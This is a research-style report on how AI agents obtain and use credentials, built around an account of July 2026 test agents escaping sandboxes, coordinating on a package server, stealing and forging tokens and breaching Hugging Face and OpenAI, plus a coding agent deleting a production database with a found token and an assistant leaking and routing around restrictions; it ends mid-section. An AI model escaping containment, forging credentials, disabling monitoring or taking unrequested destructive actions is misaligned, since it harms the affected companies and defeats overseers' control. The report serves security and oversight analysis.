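# Credential provenance in AI agent systems: how an agent can show where the secrets it uses came from

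## What credentials are and what it means to know their origin

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of AI models and conventional software. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to read a file or call an outside service. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model uses to work out its next step. To act on other systems, agents present credentials, which are data, such as a password, that a service accepts as proof that it should allow a request. Credential provenance is the record of who issued a credential, to whom, through which delegations, and how it reached the agent that now holds it.

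Suppose a coding agent sends a request to a code-hosting service with an API key, a long random string that the service created for one of its accounts. The key is valid, so the request goes through. The service's records show which account the key belongs to and what it permits, but usually not whether the account's owner or a piece of software sent the request. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes giving agents hardware-protected keys, counts this missing attribution among four failures that recur across five documented incidents. The agent's operator, the person or company running it, knows which keys it set up on purpose. Without a log of which key went into each request, though, the operator can't tell whether the agent used one of those or another key on the same machine. The only evidence available to the model is its context, which may contain the key and the name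 of the file that held it, or no trace of the key if the surrounding program attached it.

When several agents share a key to one account, the logs show which account acted but not which agent used it or who approved the action. NHIMG's *How AI agent credential management fails without session scope* calls this a provenance problem as much as an access problem. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry figure that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys.

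### Kinds of credential

A secret is a credential, or part of one, that must stay confidential. In SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026), McDaniel applies the word to anything that can be written as plain text and grants access when used. Most secrets that agents handle are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. The alternative is proof of possession, where the party presenting a token must also show that it holds a particular private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

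| Kind | Who issues it | How long it usually lasts | Bearer credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The user or an administrator sets it and the service registers it | Until someone changes it | Yes |
| API key | The service, for an account or project | Until someone revokes it, unless the service sets an expiry date | Yes |
| OAuth access token | An authorization server, after a user or administrator consents | Minutes to hours | Yes, unless the server binds it to a key |
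| OAuth refresh token | The same server | Days to months, or until revocation | Often; some servers tie it to one application |
| Signed token (JWT) | Whoever holds the signing key | Until the expiry time written inside it | Yes, unless the issuer binds it to a key |

OAuth is a protocol that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The user signs in at the service and approves a scope, which is the set of actions the application may take and resources it may use. The authorization server then issues an access token, which the application sends with each request, and often a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The access token's short life therefore provides little protection if the refresh token is stored in the same file.

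A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a format that many OAuth access tokens use. It has a short header, a set of claims and a signature. The claims typically name the issuer, the subject (the user or program the token is about), the service that should accept it and the expiry time. The issuer computes the signature from the header and claims with its private signing key, and a service checks it with the matching public key, usually without contacting the issuer. If anyone alters a claim, the check fails. Unlike an API key, a JWT therefore carries part of its history in readable form. But the signature covers only what the issuer wrote when signing, so it can't show whether someone later copied the token to another machine. Anyone who obtains the signing key can also sign whatever claims they like.

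A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The platform that hosts the account issues its credentials, which may be a long-lived key or a series of short-lived tokens. Both are normally bearer credentials. A secret store is a service that keeps credentials and releases them to callers it has checked. Some stores also create credentials on demand. HashiCorp, which makes the secret store Vault, describes a setup in which an agent's tool calls request credentials just in time and the store logs every request. Such a log is a good start on a provenance record, but it doesn't show what happens to a credential after the store releases it.

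In practice, long-lived credentials are the most common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. It found that 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens (keys that users create for their own accounts) and 8.5% used OAuth.

### How credentials reach an agent

Operators often supply a credential through an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a running program. OpenHands, a coding-agent framework, sets the variable only when a command refers to it and masks the value in the output, according to its *Secret Registry* documentation. Credentials are also commonly supplied through configuration files. For example, a developer may paste a personal access token into an MCP server's settings. The agent then authenticates as the token's owner, as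 GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, points out. With an OAuth login, the user approves the agent's access in a browser, and the program running the agent keeps the resulting tokens.

Credentials also arrive as text in the model's context. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* describes developers who write a key into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) because they assume the model needs it to call the tool. Less obviously, credentials can arrive in tool results. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* warns that an agent with command-line access can ask the secret store for a value and receive it in plain text. Auth0 recommends leaving keys in environment variables or a store and letting only the surrounding program read them, and says a secret can then safely exist on the same machine as the agent. This is sound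 advice for an agent with a fixed set of narrow tools, like the notification assistant in Auth0's example, but not for one that can run arbitrary commands, because it can read the variables itself.

Agents can use many credentials that nobody deliberately gave them. According to Ganesan, a coding agent on a developer's machine typically inherits an SSH key for logging in to other computers, a GitHub access token, a cloud profile, and a token for publishing packages. Security researchers call this ambient authority. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) finds the same arrangement in agent skills, which are installable bundles of instructions and scripts. Many frameworks run skills directly in the user's environment, where they inherit every privilege of the host program and nobody authorizes the use of any particular credential.

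A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, processes and network destinations an agent can reach. An egress allowlist names the outside destinations that the sandbox may contact. LangChain's *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* argues that an agent that needs only GitHub and a model provider should not be able to reach the rest of the internet. But an allowlist on its own checks only the destination, so it permits a request to GitHub regardless of whose token the request carries. Some sandboxes therefore add a credential broker, which holds the real credential outside the sandbox and attaches it to approved requests.

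The controls matter because outsiders can influence what an agent does. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. Kim and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker controls part of the user's input, from indirect injection, where the attacker puts the instructions in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. Either can lead an agent to obtain a credential that its task doesn't require, or to disclose one.

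### Four questions about origin

To know the provenance of an agent's credentials is to be able to answer four questions:

1. Which credentials does the agent hold?
2. Who issued each one, and to whom?
3. Who delegated it to this agent?
4. By what path did it arrive?

Listing an agent's credentials is hard because the agent in effect holds every credential its tools can read. The issuer of each credential matters because it can revoke the credential. Delegation means that a person or agent lets another agent use some of its authority. The person to whom a service issued a key may have delegated it to the agent, or may never have heard of the agent. The path is the series of files, messages and programs through which the credential passed, and after a leak the operator can use it to work out where to look for other copies.

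Services routinely run two other checks. Authenticating a credential establishes whether it is valid, meaning that the issuer created it, it has not expired, and nobody has revoked it. Authorization establishes whether it permits the requested action. Neither check requires knowing the path the credential took to reach the agent, and a service can't determine that path from a bearer credential alone. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone can copy an API key indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. Authentication can reveal part of a credential's origin, since verifying a JWT's signature establishes which issuer's key signed it. Provenance, validity and permissions can still vary independently, so an expired token may have a fully documented history and a key that permits every action may have none.

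A credential with a legitimate origin can still be misused. In the confused deputy problem, an agent with legitimately delegated authority follows instructions injected by an attacker and uses that authority for the attacker's purpose. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the agent in such a case as authorized but the use as unintended. A complete provenance record would show nothing wrong with the credential, but it would help an investigator establish whose authority the attacker had used.

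### Six origin classes

An agent can come by a credential in six ways:

- Issued to it: a secret store creates a database login for one agent, valid for one task.
- Delegated to it: a user approves an OAuth request so that an agent can read her calendar.
- Found: in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, agents used credentials of third parties that were publicly exposed, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.
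- Passed on by another agent: a coordinating agent includes a password in the instructions that it sends to a helper.
- Taken from a system: in the same attack, as GitGuardian recounts, the agents raised their level of privilege and harvested credentials for internal Hugging Face services.
- Forged: an agent obtains an issuer's signing key and signs a token that the issuer never issued.

A credential counts as taken rather than found if the agent had to get past a control to obtain it. A key in a public repository, or in a project folder the agent is free to read, counts as found. These classes describe only the last step in how an agent got a credential. If one agent takes a token from a server and sends it to a second agent, the second agent's credential is classed as received from a peer, and only the full path shows that it was originally taken.

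Ambient authority makes it hard to tell whether a developer delegated a credential to an agent or the agent found it. A developer who starts a coding agent on a laptop with a cloud key in its settings may have meant the agent to use that key, or may have forgotten it was there. The settings file and the request that reaches the cloud provider are identical in both cases. Unless someone recorded the delegation, inspecting the credential later won't show which happened.

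### A valid credential meant for somebody else

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, designed a test around this gap. They cut off transcripts of real coding sessions midway and had a second model continue them by playing the user and writing the tool results. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to upload its code and open a pull request (a proposal to merge the changes into a project). The service rejects the agent's own credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague.

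If the agent uses a colleague's credential that it found in a file, authentication succeeds because the credential is genuine and current, and authorization succeeds because the colleague is allowed to upload code. But the issuer gave the credential to the colleague, who has not delegated any authority. The user's request does not give the agent this authority either, since users can delegate only authority that they have. The project's history would then show the colleague as the uploader.

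Lim and Neo ran the scenario in 100 sessions with each of three models, and the judge flagged the behaviour in only 1 to 6 sessions per model, most often for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The accounts were simulated and each run lasted at most three exchanges, so these rates describe a test staged to tempt the agents. The case establishes the logical point however often the behaviour occurs.

A service could close part of the gap by checking more than the credential. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026), which examines attacks on agents that handle approval tokens, recommends that services tie each token to details such as the requester, resource, action and purpose. A similar rule would let the service refuse the colleague's credential when the agent presents it. The recommendation is based on observed attack traces, but the paper did not test it as a defence.

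### How published work uses the terms

No paper or standard appears to have defined "credential provenance" for AI agents. The nearest established phrase is "key provenance", which SecurView's *Key Provenance* defines as the documented history of a cryptographic key: where it was generated, how it was stored, who had access and how they used it. Other terms cover only part of this history. NHIMG's *Secrets metadata* lists a secret's owner, purpose, creation date, scope and last rotation, which gives much of the information about how the secret was issued but not the path it took afterward. The "on-behalf-of provenance" of *Delegation Without Trust* covers only delegation, and requires every step of authority to be cryptographically traceable to a grant by a human.

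"Credential" and "provenance" also have other meanings. In digital identity, a credential is often a set of signed statements about somebody, such as the university qualification in W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025). Writers in that field use a credential's "provenance" to mean proof of who created it. Constellation Research's *Verifiable Credentials and the Story Behind a Credential* treats proof that the right party holds it as a separate assurance. Writing on agents more often applies "provenance" to things other than credentials. Otsuka and colleagues use it for the origin of the agent itself. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a record of prompts, responses and decisions, and *The Troy Moment* (2026) uses it for the source and trustworthiness of a claim to have permission.

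The phrase "secret provenance" is the most likely to mislead, because Sim, an open-source platform for running agent workflows, uses it to mean tracking where a known secret goes. Sim labels the value when a run first reads it and tracks it through tools, logs and files, so that it can replace the value with its variable name before the text leaves the system. It also records which secrets each run used and under whose identity. That record begins too late to show how the secret got into the configuration or whether its owner meant it for this agent.

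## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, credential by credential

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, relying on credentials at almost every stage. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It ran in sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could install software from an internal package server. From July 8, agents reached the internet by exploiting a request-forgery flaw in that server, which let them make the server send requests on their behalf.

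The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and an unreleased research model that, according to OpenAI, did most of the damage. Agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might store material related to their tasks. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of the company's dataset workers, the machines that process datasets its users upload, and downloaded four private code repositories. The credentials they used fall into five of the six origin classes. OpenAI describes no credential that a person deliberately delegated to an agent, so the incident provides little evidence about delegation.

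### The investigations and their limits

Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, the party responsible. Hugging Face published two accounts. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on July 27 with a technical timeline. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, conducted an outside inquiry. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, where the company gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

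They took no payment, and they write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. But their inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's remedies, and they did not check OpenAI's report. Hugging Face and outsiders therefore both support the account of the thefts from Hugging Face, but much of the account of what happened inside OpenAI comes only from OpenAI.

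The test conditions also limit what anyone can infer from the incident. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, and the agents ran without its production system prompts or the second model that reviews risky actions. Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production prompt and surrounding software could cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline. That figure is OpenAI's own, but even if the effect were much smaller, the incident could not be used to estimate how often deployed agents misuse credentials.

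The incident is better evidence about how credentials work. A server that accepts a copied token will do so regardless of why the agent sent it or whether a safety classifier was running. One case is enough to show that a particular route exists.

AI agents have escaped their developers' control in other incidents, but nobody has published how many involved credentials. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the number comes from OpenAI's own reports to his office of agents escaping its control during tests. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. METR has documented 44 incidents across major developers, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face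 incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that this count also includes agents that faked results.

### Issued: one package-server credential for many workloads

The package server ran JFrog's Artifactory software. OpenAI gave its agents a credential for the server so that they could install software, and many training and evaluation workloads shared that credential. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It used the credential to leave a note on the server, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board.

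The agents did all of this without an exploit, using a valid credential that OpenAI had issued to these workloads and that permitted what they did. OpenAI's table of events calls it a reader credential, although agents could evidently write files with it. Because the agents shared the credential, every message on the board came from the same account, which hid what an investigator would most want to know: which agent wrote each message.

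OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, after agents had overloaded the server, and brought a rebuilt server online. By July 8, agents had a second message board, where they wrote messages into directory names. They did so through an interface that required no login, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Removing the credential had not stopped agents from exchanging messages, and the new messages did not carry even a shared account name.

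On July 9 the rebuilt server also issued access tokens, each valid for a year, without requiring callers to identify themselves. The tokens' issuer is certain and their signatures are presumably genuine, but no one can say to whom they were issued. Agents later tried and failed to turn that access into administrator rights.

### Found: credentials left in public places

Agents were using other people's exposed credentials two months before the attack. On May 13, an agent looking for the same missing protein file thought the file might be on Hugging Face and searched there with a user's token that was already public. This agent was allowed to browse the web through a filter, so it had not escaped. On May 26, other agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository, and one agent used a token to set up a small relay application on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI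 has found no evidence connecting the May activity to the July attack.

On the evening of July 9, an agent found a login in a public archive of leaked text posts. The login belonged to a customer of Organization 1, OpenAI's label for an unnamed company that hosts software files. Within 45 minutes, agents had uploaded their first file to the account. They used it until July 13 to store attack material and more credentials. OpenAI reports no sign that the agents breached Organization 1's own systems.

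The next morning, an agent discovered 14 user tokens that gave the agents a way into Hugging Face. The tokens were in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. The agent confirmed that the accounts had permission to write to the platform and posted the tokens to the message board. Wijk and colleagues identify the agent by its name on the board, 38148c, and add that agents had been deliberately searching for exposed Hugging Face credentials. A "found" credential can therefore be the result of a deliberate search.

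OpenAI's account traces these tokens back only as far as the dataset. Who put them there and whether the 14 owners knew remain unexplained. The account may be enough for an investigator at OpenAI, but the owners would need to know how the tokens reached the dataset to find out whether other copies exist.

One credential has no reported origin. Early on July 9, an agent posted to the board an API key for an application running on Modal, a cloud computing service, together with instructions for exploiting the application. The agents later launched the attack from that application. Willison describes the key as weak, which is consistent with an agent having guessed it, but he doesn't say that one did. OpenAI writes that the application did not require authentication, so it is unclear what the key was for.

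The published accounts don't establish who issued this key, which came before nearly everything else in the attack, or how it reached the first agent that had it. The application carried the name of CyberGym, a security benchmark, but Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face issued a correction on July 30, saying that an unknown third party had deployed the application and given it that name.

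### Passed on: credentials on the message board

Once the 14 tokens were on the board, any agent that could read it could use them, including agents in test runs that had not yet started. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents took part between July 8 and July 13. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

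According to OpenAI's table of events, an agent made a Hugging Face worker disclose its internal configuration at 04:38 on July 11. Hugging Face credentials were on the board 26 minutes later. An agent in a separate test run took one, used it to obtain a pair of cloud storage credentials, and reported on the board that the pair was valid and which storage area it opened. A GPT-5.6 agent also took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. That agent hadn't broken into anything to get the credential, which arrived as text in a message. Anyone examining its run would have to search other agents' runs to learn that the credential was stolen.

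Sometimes an agent shared a credential's location instead of the credential itself. According to Willison, the agent that discovered the Organization 1 login tested it and then told other agents where it was. An agent that followed this message would have found the login in a public archive. The login's origin class would then be "found", even though the agent would not have looked there without the message.

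The board was, by accident, the nearest thing to a provenance record that the incident produced. Messages carried names that the agents had chosen for themselves, and many stated what a credential opened or how the sender had obtained it. The record was still poor, because an agent could choose any name and Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of the messages, with some error.

Agents also left stolen material in public. A program they installed on Hugging Face's workers uploaded reports containing temporary cloud credentials to a public dataset. In other cases, agents encrypted their uploads. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) noticed two public repositories that the agents used as drop points, and its monitoring automatically catalogued their contents. Anyone could have taken an unencrypted credential from such a place and truthfully said that they found it.

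### Taken: production, cloud, cluster and VPN credentials

The 14 user tokens let agents upload datasets, which Hugging Face's workers then processed. On July 11, agent 38148c uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited a file-disclosure flaw. The worker that processed it returned private files from its machine, including the environment variables that held production credentials. That afternoon, other agents ran commands on the workers through a template-injection flaw, in which a program executes text that it should only display or store.

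The agents obtained more credentials from each machine they reached. Workers could request temporary cloud credentials, and they held tokens for service accounts on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across clusters of machines. Shortly before midnight, an agent used one of these tokens to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. It used that secret to list about 54 clusters or similar destinations and obtain an administrator's view of one. By the end of July 12, the agents also had database passwords, a private key for code repositories, every type of token for the company's messaging platform, and dozens of API keys for outside services.

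The use of a VPN key is perhaps the most instructive example. A VPN, or virtual private network, lets approved machines join a company's internal network from elsewhere. The agents used the key to enrol the outside application on Modal in Hugging Face's VPN, and from there downloaded source code that network controls otherwise protected. The network check worked as designed and admitted a machine with a valid key, but it could not determine from the key that Hugging Face had intended it for another machine.

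Credentials with limited scope restricted what an agent could do. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a single worker and could read only that worker's details; the cluster refused its requests for secrets and wider listings. In contrast, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* singles out one shared credential that carried the highest level of rights over a cluster. If this second-hand summary of Hugging Face's timeline is accurate, a shared credential was part of the problem at both companies.

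On July 19 the agents also stole credentials from OpenAI. They had gained control of the package server, and they used a known operating-system flaw to take over the machine it ran on. They then stole tokens from a system that builds and tests code, and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Any log the store kept of these requests would attribute them to the service whose credentials the agents had stolen, rather than to the agents.

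### Forged: unchecked signatures and stolen signing keys

An agent first forged a token on June 26, before the attack on Hugging Face. It used the shared package-server credential to obtain a legitimate refresh token, then submitted this with a made-up access token in which it claimed administrator rights. The made-up token had an invalid signature, but the server failed to check it and returned a new administrator token with a valid signature.

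The new token doesn't fit neatly into any class. The package server issued it, and its signature would verify as genuine. But the request that produced the token contained a fabricated claim, so the token can be classed as a forgery only if someone kept a record of that request. Agents then used the token to create two administrator accounts, and any credential those accounts received would look even more ordinary. An investigator who began with the accounts would have to work back through two valid-looking steps to find the false claim.

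Later forgeries used stolen signing keys. On July 12, agents made a token from Hugging Face's production signing material and downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's account. On July 13, they exploited an unsafe-deserialization flaw in OpenAI's package server, which rebuilt a program object from untrusted data before checking that the data was safe. This let them run code on the server and read its signing key. They used the key to sign their own administrator token, which the server accepted. Unlike the June 26 token, this one had never been issued, so checking it against a complete log of the tokens the server had issued would have exposed it.

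The July 19 episode involved different agents from a separate test run. They used another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI's report calls its next model. They came across signing-key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens, all of which earlier agents had left in a part of the package server's storage that anyone on the network could read. The new agents decrypted the key, signed a new administrator token and regained control of the server.

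The signing key was probably the one that agents had stolen on July 13, although OpenAI does not say so. If so, one group of agents stole the key, and a second group found it and used it to forge a credential. No agent had to keep running from one episode to the next. OpenAI points out that agents that can generate new administrator credentials don't need to maintain a hidden foothold in a system. For the same reason, revoking the tokens an agent is known to hold does little good while the signing key remains in use. The independent inquiry did not cover this episode, so OpenAI is the only source for it.

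On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards.

### How the two companies matched their credentials

At first, Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew only half of what had happened. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by correlating unusual signals in its security data. It then ran language models over more than 17,000 recorded events, partly to identify which credentials the attacker had touched. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and replaced them with new ones. When it disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it still did not know which model had driven the attack.

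The fuller reconstruction of July 27 covered about 17,600 actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it recovered them from the agents' own logs on an outside code sandbox and correlated them with its platform records. The company also deciphered most of the material that the agents had encrypted. Much of the credential history therefore exists because the agents left their logs behind, which a more careful intruder might not have done.

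On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Neither company suspected that OpenAI was connected to the breach. On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual identity-related requests from the package server. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and preserved files from the Organization 1 account. They found Hugging Face credentials in those files on July 20 and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them in its response to the July 16 incident.

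Willison presents this answer as the moment when OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's written account is rightly more cautious. A matching credential shows that the same secret had been in both places, but not who stole it, since OpenAI's agents had a record of picking up credentials that other people had exposed. Hugging Face had also seen the same Organization 1 account and, in its own investigation, the network name of OpenAI's package server. Together, these matches tied the theft to activity from OpenAI's systems.

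The match worked, but it took a good deal of luck. The agents had to keep copies of the credentials, OpenAI had to preserve the files, and both companies had to be able to recognise the same values. The match also came a week after the attack had ended. Even later, Hugging Face revised its figures for the length of the campaign and its description of the datasets involved, as Dubach notes. JFrog has published eight flaws in its product that it credits to OpenAI, as Willison (2026) noted on July 28, but a list of flaws can't confirm which agent used which credential.

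### OpenAI's remedies and the four questions

OpenAI's plan of action, published with its August report, includes no measure to record which credentials an agent holds, who issued them, who delegated them or how the agent got them. Several of its measures would make these questions easier to answer or less pressing, though.

| Measure | What OpenAI is changing | Effect on knowledge of origin |
|---|---|---|
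| Network isolation | Limits outside connections to approved destinations, with separate layers of enforcement | Agents can find and send fewer credentials, but nobody records the ones they have |
| Confined execution | Runs high-risk code in virtual machines and restricts the services that it can reach | Fewer credentials are within reach, but there is no inventory of them |
| Automated testing | Uses OpenAI's models to search its research systems for flaws | May remove flaws that allow theft or forgery |
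| Platform monitoring | Watches identity, network and administrative activity, and adds tripwires | May show which account requested a credential from OpenAI's systems |
| Reasoning monitoring | Examines agents' reasoning and tool use for signs of misalignment | May capture the moment when an agent finds or receives a credential |

The network measures would have blocked most of what happened at Hugging Face, because the agents could not have reached Hugging Face's systems. They would have done little to prevent the original message board, which agents built inside the network with a credential that OpenAI had given them. The incident is one example of a general difference between isolating an agent and establishing where its credentials came from.

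Monitoring of identity systems comes closest to showing who issued a credential and to whom, but only for credentials that OpenAI itself issues. It would have no record of how a Hugging Face token was created. Monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions comes closest to showing the path a credential took. A transcript could show an agent opening a public dataset, copying 14 tokens out of it and posting them for others. But OpenAI designed this system to raise alarms, and describes no log that follows a credential from one agent's run to the next. If an agent received a token from the board, its transcript would not show how the token got there.

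OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made that judgement in hindsight and no outsider has verified it. According to the account of California's complaint in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A provenance record that relied on the same monitoring would have the same weakness.

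OpenAI took its most direct action on credentials before it published the plan. It withdrew the shared package-server credential in early July, and after July 20 it removed the package server from its research sandboxes. Taking a credential away from agents is often better than tracing it, but both steps dealt with a credential that OpenAI knew it had issued, whereas the 14 tokens came from outside. With a record of origin, OpenAI could have learned on July 10 that its agents held those tokens, ten days before its responders found out, although Hugging Face's servers would still have accepted them.

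Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents, and OpenAI's later steps have gone beyond such controls. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that by October the company had paused training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, until stricter safeguards are ready. When California sued in November, a spokesperson told Boone that the company's measures were technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions or goals. As the press described them, none of these steps concerns where an agent's credentials come from. A spokesperson's summary could easily omit a change to internal logging, so the August plan is still the better evidence that OpenAI has not announced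 one.

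## Other incidents in which agents used or exposed credentials

Four incidents smaller than the Hugging Face intrusion each started with a credential that someone had left where an agent or an intruder could reach it. Two involved coding agents doing ordinary work for their own users. In the other two, an outsider got a key out of an agent or sent an agent to look for one. A record of where the credential came from could have stopped only one of the four. Such a record helps only if somebody checks it before a request goes out, and an intruder has no reason to check.

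### PocketOS: a token for managing domains

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to manage reservations, customers and vehicles. It kept its production database, the live one its customers depend on, with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* a little over 30 hours after the database was deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

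The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. By Crane's account, it decided on its own to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and looked for an API token that would let it do so. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. A single request took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the backups stored in it.

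The token belongs in the "found" class, since the agent could read the file freely and nobody had delegated the token to it. The case resembles the scenario Lim and Neo staged, in which one credential failed and a working one was nearby. But this token belonged to the company the agent was working for, so the request carried no colleague's name that might have looked out of place. Railway handled the request like any other authenticated one.

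Crane blames the token's scope. He writes that Railway's users can't limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, and had been asking for such limits for years. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and contradicts part of this. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project and even one environment within it, and lets users grant outside applications more detailed permissions through OAuth. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

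Both men may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists limits on where a project token works but mentions none on what it can do there. A token for managing live services' domains would presumably have to work in production, so a project token might have deleted the same volume. A token restricted to domain changes could not have deleted it. Of Railway's options, only OAuth seems to come close to offering that restriction, and Railway designed it for third-party applications.

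The lasting damage was smaller than Crane feared. When he wrote, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and he had spent the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and Railway has now added the same delay to the interface the agent used.

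Crane also quotes from the explanation the agent wrote when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had taken a destructive step nobody requested. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since a model composes such explanations afterwards from the text in its context. Still, the quoted passage describes the deletion as the agent's mistake but never mentions the token it used, which came from an unrelated file.

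Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, where the user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects to open, and no token is left on disk. This is an improvement, but an agent that can run commands can still call Railway directly with any older token it finds on the machine, which is how PocketOS lost its volume. His claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

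### NordLayer: one token in a file full of passwords

An agent can expose credentials without misusing any of them. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a quality assurance engineer who asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an external AI service.

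At one point the assistant was working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, so it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

The GitLab token counts as delegated because the project's instructions directed the assistant to it. The other credentials in the file, which were unrelated to code review, count as found, although the assistant was not looking for them and saw them only because it read the entire file to get one line. TechRadar reports exposure but no misuse, so the damage depends largely on what the AI service stores and who can read it. The account comes from NordLayer, a security company that detected the sessions with its own product, AI Scout, and has a commercial interest in publicising such cases.

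NordLayer also found an employee who wanted an assistant to read pages in Confluence, the company's documentation system. The assistant's official MCP connection appeared to block those pages. The employee asked whether an API token would give it access instead, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. Such a token would have a legitimate origin, since the service issues it to an employee who knowingly delegates it to the assistant. But the company had applied its restriction to the MCP connection, and the token bypassed it. A complete history of the token would not have shown that the company wanted to keep the assistant out.

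### METR: a key that an agent gave away

METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, had lost one of its own credentials a few months earlier. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine with a web dashboard (METR, 2026). The dashboard was supposed to require a Google login, but its code, which the researcher had largely left to an AI to write, had a fail-open flaw that let everyone in when the login check broke. The dashboard was open to the internet for several days.

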